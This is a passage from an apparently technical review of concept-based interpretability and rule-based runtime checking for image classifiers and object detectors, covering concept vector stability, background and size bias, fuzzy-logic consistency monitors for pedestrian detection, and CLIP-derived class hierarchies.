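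The same problem affects the relevant concepts, because they are related to the network's output by definition. For example, every war train is of type A. Suppose half of the test images show war trains and a fifth of the others show empty trains, which are also type A. A probe that detected only type A would correctly label all the war trains and four fifths of the other images, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. Some of the advantage of relevant concepts may therefore come from the output class.

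De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite addressed this by covering parts of each image with a grey square and recording how the probe's output changed. Covering the only passenger car, for instance, lowered the output of the passenger-car probe. They examined 1,200 such maps by eye and could explain the result in 94 per cent of the images. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the right parts of the drawings, although a grey square may also change how the network classifies the train.

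A more direct remedy is to use pairs of images that differ in only one respect. In the traffic study, both images in a pair have the same background, so a probe cannot use it to tell whether a pedestrian is present. The probes trained on simulated scenes also detected pedestrians in real street photographs with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy, so they hadn't merely learned a quirk of the simulator.

Yet even these pairs don't show which concept the probe has found. Each pair shows the same road with and without a pedestrian, so a probe could succeed by detecting any object in the road. In most of the models, the direction for a pedestrian's presence was more similar to the direction for a barrel's presence than to those for other concepts. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes had found a general concept of presence. That concept is too broad for an ontology that distinguishes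 pedestrians from cyclists and barrels. Testing for pedestrians specifically would require pairs in which a cyclist or a barrel replaces the pedestrian, as well as changes to the background and the pedestrian's size.

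## Changing background, size and subtype to test a concept vector

A vector that stands for the concept of a pedestrian should detect pedestrians on the pavement and in the road, near the camera and far from it, adults as well as children. Researchers can therefore test a concept vector by changing something that makes no difference to the concept and checking whether detection gets worse. If it does, there are three places to look for the cause:

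- The example images may all share a background, so that the probe learns the background along with the concept.
- The probe may have had too few images to find a reliable direction, or one direction may not be enough for everything the concept covers.
- The network may encode a pedestrian in the road differently from one on a pavement, or may hardly encode the one in the road at all.

Retraining the probe on more varied examples usually helps to show why detection failed. If detection recovers, the network contained the information and the original examples were too uniform. If it doesn't, a larger probe can show whether the layer holds the information in a form that no single direction captures.

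### Does repeated training give the same vector?

A difference between two vectors means little unless we know how much vectors differ when nothing relevant has changed. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation by training every concept vector 15 times from different starting conditions. The study used the concepts head, torso and legs in three object detectors, and stripes, zigzags and dots in three image classifiers. Each concept had 100 images, 80 of them for training.

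They compared the 15 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also computed each vector's F1 score on the remaining images. The table shows the averages for one layer of SSD, one of the detectors.

| Form of the vector | Cosine similarity between runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per neuron | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One weight per position | 0.73 | 0.42 |
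| One weight per neuron and position | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The vectors in the last row detected the concepts well, but their cosine similarity of 0.58 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, so a good score doesn't guarantee that training finds the same direction each time. In a layer with 512 neurons and a 14 by 14 grid, such a vector has 100,352 weights. Many different directions can separate 80 images equally well, and the starting conditions determine which one training finds. A vector with one weight per neuron has only 512 weights. The vectors with one weight per position were poor detectors because they ignore which neurons are active.

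Mikriukov and colleagues recommend one weight per neuron for most purposes, and at least 40 to 60 example images. Increasing the number of images to 80 usually made little difference. Their body-part images were patches of photographs on a background of random noise, so vectors from natural photographs may vary more.

A linear probe also needs images without the concept, which researchers often choose at random. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the concept vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They found the same relationship in experiments on images, text and tables, with N between 10 and 300.

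Even with a precise vector, TCAV scores often remain unstable, because they count only the sign of each image's value, and a value close to zero can switch sign between runs. *α-TCAV* (2026) contains the same warning. Averaging the scores of s independent runs solves this problem, because the variance falls in proportion to 1/s. Someone with 2,000 random images should therefore use them all in one run to get a stable vector, but divide them among many runs and average the results to get a stable score.

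Poor repeatability suggests a problem with the probe or the number of images, since the network is the same in every run. Reducing the number of the probe's weights or adding images should help. Good repeatability is weaker evidence, because any flaw in the example images affects every run. Changing those images is more informative. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work in which two image collections gave vectors with low cosine similarity for the same concept. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), vectors can also depend on where in the image the concept appears, and vectors from different layers can lead to conflicting conclusions.

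### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

The background can influence even a probe that examines one position at a time. Each activation in a convolutional network depends on a patch of the image around its position, so the activations at a pedestrian's feet also depend on the ground.

To measure this influence, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds (*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, 2025). They tested 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. The seven networks were three convolutional classifiers, two vision transformers and two object detectors. For each concept, they trained Net2Vec probes, which mark where the concept appears in an image.

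They produced the backgrounds in three ways:

- a photograph of a scene from the Places205 collection
- a patchwork of eight irregular cells, each filled with a piece of a scene photograph
- a synthetic scene, such as a jungle or a desert, from an image generator.

For the main test, they sorted scene photographs into ten kinds and compared the IoU on each kind with that on a mixture of all ten. The table gives the relative change in per cent for probes trained on the original photographs, averaged across the networks using one late layer from each. For example, a change of −6.8 per cent would lower a car probe's IoU from 0.50 on mixed backgrounds to about 0.47.

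| Concept | Field | Indoors | Engine room | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.8 |
| bus | +4.8 | −14.8 | −21.5 | −3.4 |
| bicycle | +10.9 | −10.1 | −35.0 | +0.3 |
| person | +1.1 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −2.3 |
| cat | −1.9 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +2.1 |

Engine rooms had by far the largest effect, lowering the IoU by an average of 18 per cent over the 20 Pascal concepts. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that engine rooms are difficult because of their rich texture. Roads lowered the IoU for 15 of the 20 concepts, but by only 2.4 per cent on average.

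Schwalbe and colleagues call the weakness on roads alarming and warn that a probe may miss animals there, but their figures for animals give little support to this warning. The change on roads was −0.9 per cent for red foxes, +0.2 for cows and +1.2 for sheep. The drops were much larger for street signs (−9.7) and park benches (−7.2).

The result for cars is hard to interpret because photographs of highways often contain cars. The ground-truth mask covers only the pasted car, so a probe that also correctly marks a real car in the background gets a lower IoU. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding backgrounds for which a classifier ranked the pasted concept among its five most likely classes. They acknowledge that this filter is imperfect. It could easily miss a small car in a picture that the classifier labels as something else.

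The effect of an easy background can also be mistaken for bias. Chairs gained 13.9 per cent in fields, more than cows did, although few photographs show a chair in a field. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the plain background, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues infer from the good results for animals in fields that the probes use vegetation as evidence of an animal. The evidence of bias is stronger for cats, which gained 8.4 per cent indoors, where most other concepts lost, and which are often photographed indoors.

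Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new probes on objects with randomised backgrounds. The new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the originals and gave a higher IoU on randomised test images, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One random background per training image was enough, and patchwork backgrounds had no clear advantage over simple pasting. Cow, dog, dining table, motorbike and person were among the concepts that improved most, so much of the bias in their original vectors had probably come from the example images.

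If a probe still does badly on roads after such training, the network may encode the object less clearly there, or roads may be a difficult background. Comparing several concepts helps to tell which. A drop for nearly all of them suggests a difficult background, while a drop for cows alone suggests that the network has trouble with cows on roads. The next step would be to run the complete detector on the same pasted images, because Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether biased concept vectors predict detection failures.

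### Body parts at different sizes

A distant pedestrian may be only a few dozen pixels tall. If a network used different directions for near and distant legs, a vector trained mostly on near legs would miss the distant ones. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested whether this happens for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The networks were the classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN.

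The annotations give the positions of people's joints but not the outlines of their limbs, so Schwalbe drew lines between the joints to mark arms and legs, and dots to mark hands, feet and eyes. Schwalbe also estimated each person's full height in the image from the distances between joints and standard body proportions. A limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is, so Schwalbe used the largest estimate when there were several. The experiments covered three size groups, measured relative to the image: far (0.2 to 0.38), middle (0.38 to 0.71) and close (0.71 to 1.33).

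The original Net2Vec method was almost useless for body parts. Its average IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05, which a probe can reach by marking every pixel in the image. Schwalbe replaced the method's error measure with one based on the overlap between the predicted mask P and the correct mask M:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ(M · P) / (ΣM + ΣP)

The sums in the Dice loss run over all pixels. If a leg covers 2 per cent of an image, a mask that covers everything has a loss of 1 − 0.04 / 1.02 = 0.96, while a perfect mask has a loss of 0. Marking only the leg therefore lowers the loss a lot. Schwalbe also used a different optimisation method, smaller batches of images and a higher learning rate. Leaving out Net2Vec's threshold for each neuron made no difference to the results and meant that the activations for the whole dataset did not have to be held in memory.

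The first comparison used vectors trained on people of all sizes. Their IoU varied between the size groups, but by no more than Schwalbe expected, since an error of one grid position lowers IoU much more for a small hand than for a large one.

A stricter test used vectors trained on a single size group. If the network had a separate code for distant legs, a vector trained only on distant legs should detect them better than a general one. In some cases it did worse, which suggests that the sizes share at least part of their representation. In the best layers, the single-size vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the general vector. The vector for distant people differed most.

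Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size, but a cosine similarity of little more than 0.7 suggests that size has some effect on the direction. By comparison, in the repeatability experiments, which used other images and networks, vectors with one weight per neuron usually had a similarity above 0.9 when only the starting conditions changed. Weighted sums of the single-size vectors also failed to reproduce the general vector exactly, reaching a similarity of at most 0.95.

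Schwalbe also excluded the smallest people, who are the hardest to detect. In the simulated traffic scenes, probes for pedestrians became less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, so size invariance within the tested range doesn't guarantee detection at a distance.

When a general vector misses distant legs, a researcher can train another one on distant legs alone. If the new vector works, the network has the information, and the general vector may have missed it because its training examples included too few distant people. A more balanced set would correct that. If balancing doesn't help, the network probably uses different directions for different sizes, which a single vector can't capture. If even the specialised vector fails, the layer's grid may be too coarse. Enlarging the part of the photograph that contains the person would test this, because the legs would cover more grid positions.

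Schwalbe also tried probes that covered a larger area around each position, in case a single position was too small to show a whole limb. These probes did somewhat better, but the best layer for each concept rarely changed.

### One vector per image

Someone who tests for a size effect has to suspect it beforehand. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, developed a method that can reveal subgroups nobody has thought to label. A local concept embedding is a concept vector trained on a single image. For cars, the method works as follows:

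1. Take one photograph with the outlines of its cars, and train a probe to separate the positions on the cars from the rest of that photograph.
2. Do the same for every other photograph of cars, which gives one vector per photograph.
3. Merge the most similar vectors into groups, then the most similar groups into larger ones, and so on.
4. Average the vectors in a group to get a vector for that subgroup, which can also detect cars in new photographs.

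Mikriukov and colleagues applied this to six networks, using 19 classes of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO. In the two object detectors, the vectors for cars formed groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had groups only for near and mid-distance cars. Classifiers usually learn from photographs in which the main object is large, and their later layers have coarse grids, so they may not represent small cars well. The number of groups depends partly on judgement, because the researchers chose by hand where to stop merging.

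These groups don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size, because vectors can be fairly similar overall and still form groups. A local vector also depends on the background in its photograph, and distant cars tend to appear in different surroundings from near ones. The influence of background is clear in the vectors for people, which form groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. An ontology that divides people into pedestrians and cyclists would not contain these groups.

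To tell whether a subgroup reflects the object or its surroundings, a researcher could paste the same car onto many backgrounds and train a vector on all the pictures together. If near and distant cars still formed separate groups, the backgrounds could not be the reason. Mikriukov and colleagues propose such vectors for future work.

### Overlapping classes and outliers

Local vectors also show which classes the probes represent similarly. Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the vectors from all classes and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common class in their group. A group of 60 cars, 30 trucks and 10 buses has a purity of 0.6. In each network's best layer, purity on MS COCO ranged from 0.30 for MobileNetV3 to 0.61 for SWIN, a vision transformer. On Pascal VOC, which has simpler scenes, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.72. More than 20 per cent of the vectors' nearest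 neighbours belonged to a different class.

Car, truck and bus overlapped in all six networks, as did bus and train, and cat and dog. Mikriukov and colleagues found two causes for the overlap among road vehicles. Some annotators had marked the same region as both a car and a truck, which is a fault in the example images. The truck class was also very broad, including vans, pickups and articulated lorries, so dividing it into narrower classes might reduce the overlap.

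The method itself may add to the overlap. A probe can separate a truck from the road and sky in one photograph by using a signal for vehicles in general, and the same signal would work for a car in the next photograph. Similar vectors therefore don't prove that the network confuses cars with trucks. They may even come from a shared representation of motor vehicles, as we would expect if the network represented an ontology's categories. Training a probe to tell cars from trucks directly would settle whether the network distinguishes them.

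Some vectors lie far from all the others in their class. Mikriukov and colleagues found these outliers by adding up each vector's distances to the rest. The outliers came from images such as a capybara with a faulty mask that covered only its outline, a person with only a hand visible, and blurred or distorted cats. The faulty mask is a labeling problem, while the other images may be difficult for the network.

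An odd vector can also come from failed training. In tests on 950 MS COCO images, some probes had an IoU of 0 even with the best settings. This happened for 0.1 per cent of images in one layer of MobileNetV3, but for 22 per cent in one layer of the detector YOLOv5 and 97 per cent in the earliest tested layer of SWIN. Very small objects were a common cause, because their masks could disappear when shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels.

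Raising the resolution to 200 by 200 pixels lowered the share of probes that failed in the YOLOv5 layer from 22 to 6.5 per cent, so many of those failures were due to the low resolution and were not evidence of what the network had learned. In the SWIN layer, 72 per cent of the probes still failed. This layer processes the image in small separate windows, and Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that it has not yet combined the parts of an object.

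## Checking whether detected concepts obey the ontology's rules

An ontology's rules connect concepts, so they can expose errors that tests of single concepts would miss. If a probe finds a leg in a photograph and the detector finds no person there, at least one of them is probably wrong. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used this idea to test person detectors in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. Training the leg probe takes labelled images, but afterwards the test needs no new labels, because a program can detect the conflict without knowing what the photograph shows. The test could therefore run in a moving car.

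### From a rule to a score for each image

The rule is "heads and limbs belong to a person". For every pixel p, it requires:

BodyPart(p) → there is a pixel q with Person(q) and CloseBy(p, q)

The test works as follows:

1. Run the image through the detector and apply probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to its inner layers. As in Net2Vec, each probe outputs a mask the size of the image, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel.
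2. Combine the five values at each pixel with "or" to get one value for "body part".
3. Turn the detector's boxes into a person value for each pixel. Pixels inside a box get the box's confidence score, and pixels outside all boxes get 0.
4. Look for high person values at or near each pixel.
5. Compute the truth value of the rule at each pixel. The alarm value is 1 minus this truth value.
6. Average the alarm values over every window of 33 by 33 pixels. The highest average is the alarm score for the image.

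A window is about as tall as a typical head in the test images, so a few stray pixels can't trigger an alarm on their own. The alarm values for single pixels are also useful because they show where the problem is, so a car could ignore a warning about a region far from its path.

### Working out one pixel

Boolean logic has only true and false, so using it requires a threshold that turns the probe's output into one or the other. Fuzzy logic allows every truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "if ... then" with arithmetic. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three standard versions of fuzzy logic with Boolean logic.

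Suppose the arm probe outputs 0.9 at a pixel, the other probes output 0, and the only box around the pixel has a confidence of 0.2. The value for "body part" is then a = 0.9 and the value for "person" is b = 0.2.

| Logic | a or b | If a then b | Truth value here | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
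| Product | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | true if either value reaches 0.5 | false only if a reaches 0.5 and b does not | false | 1 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the pixel raises an alarm in all four logics. The results differ more in borderline cases. If the values were 0.51 and 0.49, Boolean logic would give the highest possible alarm value, while Łukasiewicz logic would give only 0.02. The choice of "or" also affects the result. Five probes that each output 0.1 give a body-part value of 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic, where they are added up, but only 0.1 in Gödel logic.

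The table uses the strong implication, "not a, or b". The alternative, the residuated implication, is fully true whenever a is no larger than b. Otherwise it equals b in Gödel logic and b/a in product logic, which here gives 0.2 and 0.22. In Łukasiewicz logic the two forms are identical. The residuated form can cause false alarms on empty background. For example, a body-part value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.01 both indicate that nothing is there, but the Gödel version has a truth value of 0.01 and triggers an alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues used the strong form because the residuated form produced many false alarms in preliminary tests.

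Nearness can also be a matter of degree. The probes' grids are coarse, and an enlarged arm mask often spills over the edge of the person, which breaks the rule along the outline. To tolerate this, the program can compute closeness from the distance d between two pixels:

CloseBy(p, q) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

With σ = 6 pixels, for example, a pixel 4 pixels away has a closeness of 0.8. If its person value is 0.9, product logic gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "near a person", and an arm value of 0.9 no longer raises an alarm. Counting nearby pixels improved the results somewhat but needed a lot of memory. In the main experiments, Schwalbe and colleagues therefore required a person at the pixel itself and relied on the averaging in step 6 to smooth out the edges.

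### Calibrating the probes

Treating probe outputs as truth values makes sense only if an output of 0.9 means much the same for every probe. A probe is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the pixels it scores at 0.9 show the concept, and likewise for other values.

The Dice loss, which had made body-part probes usable in Schwalbe's earlier study, produced poorly calibrated probes. On Mask R-CNN, the largest gap between a probe's confidence and the true frequency averaged 62 percentage points. Training with cross-entropy, a standard error measure for probabilities, reduced the gap to 15 points. Cross-entropy with extra weight on rare concepts produced a gap of 88 points, because the weighting favors probes that overestimate how common the concept is.

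Schwalbe and colleagues then adjusted the cross-entropy probes with a Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty in the probes' weights and accounts for it in their output. This lowered the gap only from 14.6 to 14.0 points, so the choice of training loss mattered much more.

### How well the alarms find missed people

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, using photographs from MS COCO that they had not used to train the probes. They called an image faulty if pixels belonging to people the detector missed filled at least half of any 33 by 33 window. They counted pixels and images rather than people, so their results don't give the share of pedestrians missed.

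The table compares Boolean logic without calibration and Łukasiewicz logic with calibration. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random faulty image has a higher alarm score than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure for whole images | Mask R-CNN, Boolean | Mask R-CNN, fuzzy | EfficientDet, Boolean | EfficientDet, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
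| F1, alarm threshold 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.295 | 0.421 | 0.592 |
| F1, best threshold | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 0.755 |

Fuzzy logic had a large advantage at the default threshold, but most of it disappeared when each version used its best threshold. Fuzzy logic is therefore mainly helpful when there are no labelled images for choosing a threshold. Calibration made little difference to any of these scores. The AUC for single pixels was higher, between 0.83 and 0.85, and again nearly the same for all versions.

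The F1 scores make the monitor look better than it is, because faulty images were common. About 28 per cent of the images were faulty for Mask R-CNN, so an alarm on every image would give an F1 of 0.43. For EfficientDet, the share was probably about 58 per cent, so the same approach would give an F1 of about 0.73. The 58 per cent estimate comes from a score that gives recall much more weight than precision. The best value of that score was 0.993 for all versions of the monitor, which is exactly what an alarm on every image would give if 58 per cent were faulty.

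Schwalbe and colleagues highlight two settings for EfficientDet. In the first, the monitor found at least 98 per cent of the faulty images with a precision of at least 60 per cent. If 580 of 1,000 images were faulty, it would find 568 of them and raise about 380 false alarms on the 420 sound images, which is hardly better than flagging every image. In the second, it found at least 10 per cent of the faulty images with a precision of at least 95 per cent. On the same 1,000 images, it would find 58 faulty ones and raise about 3 false alarms. The monitor is therefore more convincing as a source of rare, reliable warnings than as a way to catch most errors.

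The check couldn't have caught everything, because the rule applies only where a probe finds a body part, and some body parts, such as the torso, had no probe.

Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the most serious violations individually. When an object in front of a person split the visible body into separate parts, Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around the person. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Engineers could respond to both errors by adding such images to the training data. Other violations came from animals and puppets with features that resembled a person's.

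### Boxes without body parts

The reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", can reveal boxes drawn where there is no person. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a confident box as false if annotated people covered less than 20 per cent of it. Such boxes were rare, at 1.6 per cent for Mask R-CNN and 0.03 per cent for EfficientDet. For Mask R-CNN, the AUC was 0.93, but the best F1 was only 0.25. A monitor would have this F1 if, for example, it caught half of the false boxes and raised five false alarms for each one it caught.

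Both rules rely on probes that read the detector's own activations, so whatever misleads the detector may mislead the probes too. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a separate network to look for false boxes. This network crops each box and converts the crop into an edge image that is largely independent of colour and lighting. It then estimates whether each of ten parts, such as heads, arms, wheels and licence plates, is present, and uses only these estimates to decide between person and car. If its decision differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm.

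This design, called a concept bottleneck model, works with any detector because it needs only the image and the boxes. The conversion to edges also made it more robust. In artificial fog, it recognised people with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 35 per cent for the same kind of model without the conversion. But the model no longer has a written rule that an engineer can read or change, because the network learned from examples how parts indicate a person or a car.

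Keser and colleagues tested it on two detectors, YOLOv5 and SqueezeDet. For SqueezeDet they used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. Recall is the share of false or badly placed boxes that raised an alarm.

| Detector and images | Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, MS COCO | person | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| YOLOv5, MS COCO | car | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | pedestrian | 0.83 | 0.01 |
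| SqueezeDet, KITTI | car | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after further training | pedestrian | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI, after further training | car | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Without further training, the monitor missed nearly all the errors, though some of these were not real errors. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 boxes that supposedly contained no object of the predicted class, and found that most had been counted as errors because annotations were missing or inaccurate. Other boxes cut off part of an object, and their contents alone don't show whether the rest is hidden behind a tree or the box is misplaced.

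The further training made a large difference, but it required labelling SqueezeDet's boxes from about 3,700 images as right or wrong. The monitor lost two of its original advantages because it now needed new labels and was specialised for one detector. It may also have learned typical signs of SqueezeDet's mistakes instead of checking for body parts.

Missed people are harder for this approach to catch, because there is no box to check. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared a detector's inner activations with those of a large, separately trained vision network instead of using rules. A mismatch suggests that the detector has overlooked someone. On MS COCO, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, setting aside the flagged images raised the share of people found in the remaining ones from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. This is a much stronger result for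 missed people than the body-part rule achieved, although the detectors and measures differ. However, engineers can't tell from a mismatch between activations which concept went wrong.

### Larger sets of rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides 243 rules for 41 labels that describe road users, their actions and their locations in driving videos. Most of the rules forbid combinations of labels, such as a traffic light being both red and green. Others link actions to road users, such as a rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

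They applied the rules to the outputs of six video models rather than to inner activations. At every threshold they tried, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule. At strict thresholds, many of these violations may only reflect missing labels. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, because every box must have a road user or traffic light, and every road user must have a location.

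Giunchiglia and colleagues also made the models' outputs satisfy the rules, by penalising violations during training and correcting the final outputs. Their best model then violated none of the 243 rules, and its average precision, a standard measure of detection, rose from 30.8 to 31.8 per cent. A model can therefore satisfy every rule and still make many errors. For instance, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist may be consistent with the rest of the prediction.

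Checking rules about inner concepts usually requires a labelled set of images for each probe. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They trained a linear map from the activations of an image classifier, ResNet18, to CLIP's activation space, where a phrase such as "a photo of wheels" already has a direction. A typical rule was "if the output is truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears".

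Besides testing individual images, they used a solver to search whole regions of the activation space for any point that broke the rule. If the solver found none, that proved the rule held throughout the region. The proofs succeeded only for small regions, some of which contained a single image. Many of the violations seem to have come from combinations of activations that no real photograph would produce. The proofs also depend on the map to CLIP, which was approximate.

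Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used these comparisons to monitor a network for errors. For each new image, they compared all pairs of 18 concepts and checked whether the pattern was more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified images. The monitor detected errors with about 80 per cent accuracy. But in the earlier study, ResNet18 classified about 97 per cent of the test images correctly. If the monitor were 80 per cent accurate for both correct and incorrect classifications, it would catch about 26 errors in 1,000 such images and raise about 190 false alarms.

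Each of these checks applies to a single moment or short clip. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes rules about how a scene changes over time, which are checked directly on a network's activations. Such rules could cover a pedestrian who disappears between frames.

### Interpreting broken and satisfied rules

When a limb appears without a person, the detector may have missed someone or the probe may be wrong. Even at the best threshold, the probes' masks for wrists had an IoU of only 0.18 on Mask R-CNN and 0.15 on EfficientDet. One way to find the cause is to replace the probes' outputs with the annotators' masks for the same image and check the rule again. If the violation disappears, the probe was wrong.

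A network's outputs can break a rule even when they are correct. For example, a shop-window dummy and a person in an advertisement both have arms, but neither is a pedestrian. Rules about anatomy can also fail more often for some people, such as those with an amputated limb or in loose clothing, who may show fewer of the expected parts. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that such rules could lead to unfair safety guarantees.

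A satisfied rule is harder to interpret, because if the probes find no limbs and the detector finds no person, the rule is true at every pixel, even if someone is standing in the road. A network that recognised nothing would get a perfect score. Averages over whole images have the same problem, since most pixels are background. Mask R-CNN's average truth value was at least 0.991 and EfficientDet's at least 0.975, although EfficientDet missed people in more than half of the images by the estimate above. Averaging only over pixels where a probe finds a body part, and reporting how many such pixels there are, would be more informative.

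A network can also satisfy a rule while confusing two concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule treats both in the same way, a network that mistook every pedestrian for a red light would still satisfy it. Similarly, swapping the arm and leg probes would not change any of the truth values of the rule about limbs.

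As with the justifications in the train study, compliance doesn't show that a network relies on the concepts in the rule. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on traffic signs with small added coloured rectangles that revealed the class. If the probe for octagons never fired, the rule "a red octagon is a stop sign" would be true for every image. Dankworth and colleagues observed high compliance in networks that relied on the rectangles, so they decided against using compliance as their main measure.

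They used the rules to create difficult training images instead. A program made tiny changes to an image until the network broke a rule, for example until the probes found a red octagon but the output was no longer "stop sign". Further training on these images raised a vision transformer's F1 on the signs with rectangles from 0.13 to 0.94. But training on images changed in the usual way, to make the output wrong regardless of any rule, raised it to 0.93, so most of the improvement did not depend on the rules.

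## Extracting a class hierarchy from CLIP and comparing it with a given one

People supply all the rules in these checks. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) instead grouped classes by the similarity of a network's vectors for them and treated the resulting tree as the class hierarchy the network had learned. An engineer can then compare that tree with an existing ontology.

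CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text, which output vectors of the same length. Training on captioned images raised the cosine similarity between each image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. CLIP can therefore classify photographs without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

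### From ten class names to a tree

Keser and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes: airplane, car, ship, truck, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. They built the tree as follows:

1. Compute CLIP's text vector for each class name.
2. Merge the two closest classes into a group, then the next closest pair of classes or groups, and so on until one group contains all ten.
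3. Take the mean of the vectors in each group as the vector of a parent class.
4. Look up the group's classes in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and collect the concepts linked to them as candidate names.
5. Compute each candidate's text vector and name the parent after the closest one.

This procedure returns a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones, so the tree alone is not evidence that CLIP represents a hierarchy. The method also assumes that a text vector can represent images of its class, although plots showed text and image vectors in separate regions. It also assumes that a parent class's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, which Keser and colleagues concede is not always true.

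The names also need caution, because a parent in the tree is not always a class that its children are kinds of. Besides "is a", the ConceptNet links include "has a", "part of", "has property" and "made of". Keser and colleagues allowed all five so that the tree could reveal other kinds of grouping, such as a shared indoor background.

### Fidelity and human-alignedness

To classify an image through the tree, a program starts at the top and moves at each fork to the child whose vector is most similar to the image's, until it reaches one of the ten classes. Fidelity compares the result with direct classification:

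fidelity = accuracy through the tree / accuracy of direct classification

Human-alignedness is simply the accuracy through the tree on images that people have labelled.

The two ways of classifying can give different answers. Suppose the vectors are directions in a plane, with truck at 30 degrees and ship at −30, so their parent, vehicle, lies at 0. Horse is at 60 and dog at 80, so animal lies at 70. An image at 40 degrees is closest to truck, so classifying it directly gives truck. But it is 40 degrees from vehicle and only 30 from animal, so classifying it with the tree gives animal first and then horse.

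| Network and prompt | Direct accuracy | Accuracy through the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class name only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, "a photo of a ..." | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B-32, class name only | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-32, "a photo of a ..." | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| ViT-L-14, class name only | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L-14, "a photo of a ..." | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

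The names refer to CLIP's image network. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other two are vision transformers. With the longer prompt, all three trees were nearly as accurate as direct classification. Two methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers. For ViT-L-14, direct classification was wrong on 5 per cent of the images and the tree on 8 per cent, so they may have disagreed on 3 to 13 per cent. Keser and colleagues say future work should compare the individual predictions.

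"Human-alignedness" is a misleading name, because accuracy depends on the final class, not on whether the intermediate groups make sense. A tree that grouped birds with airplanes because both appear against the sky could still classify both correctly.

The ResNet-50 tree with an accuracy of 0.46 first separates out vehicles and then tests for "meat". Keser and colleagues give this unnatural order as one reason for the low accuracy. But the classification appears to use the parents' mean vectors rather than their names, in which case calling the group "animal" would not have changed the result. The odd name may come from the wide choice of ConceptNet links.

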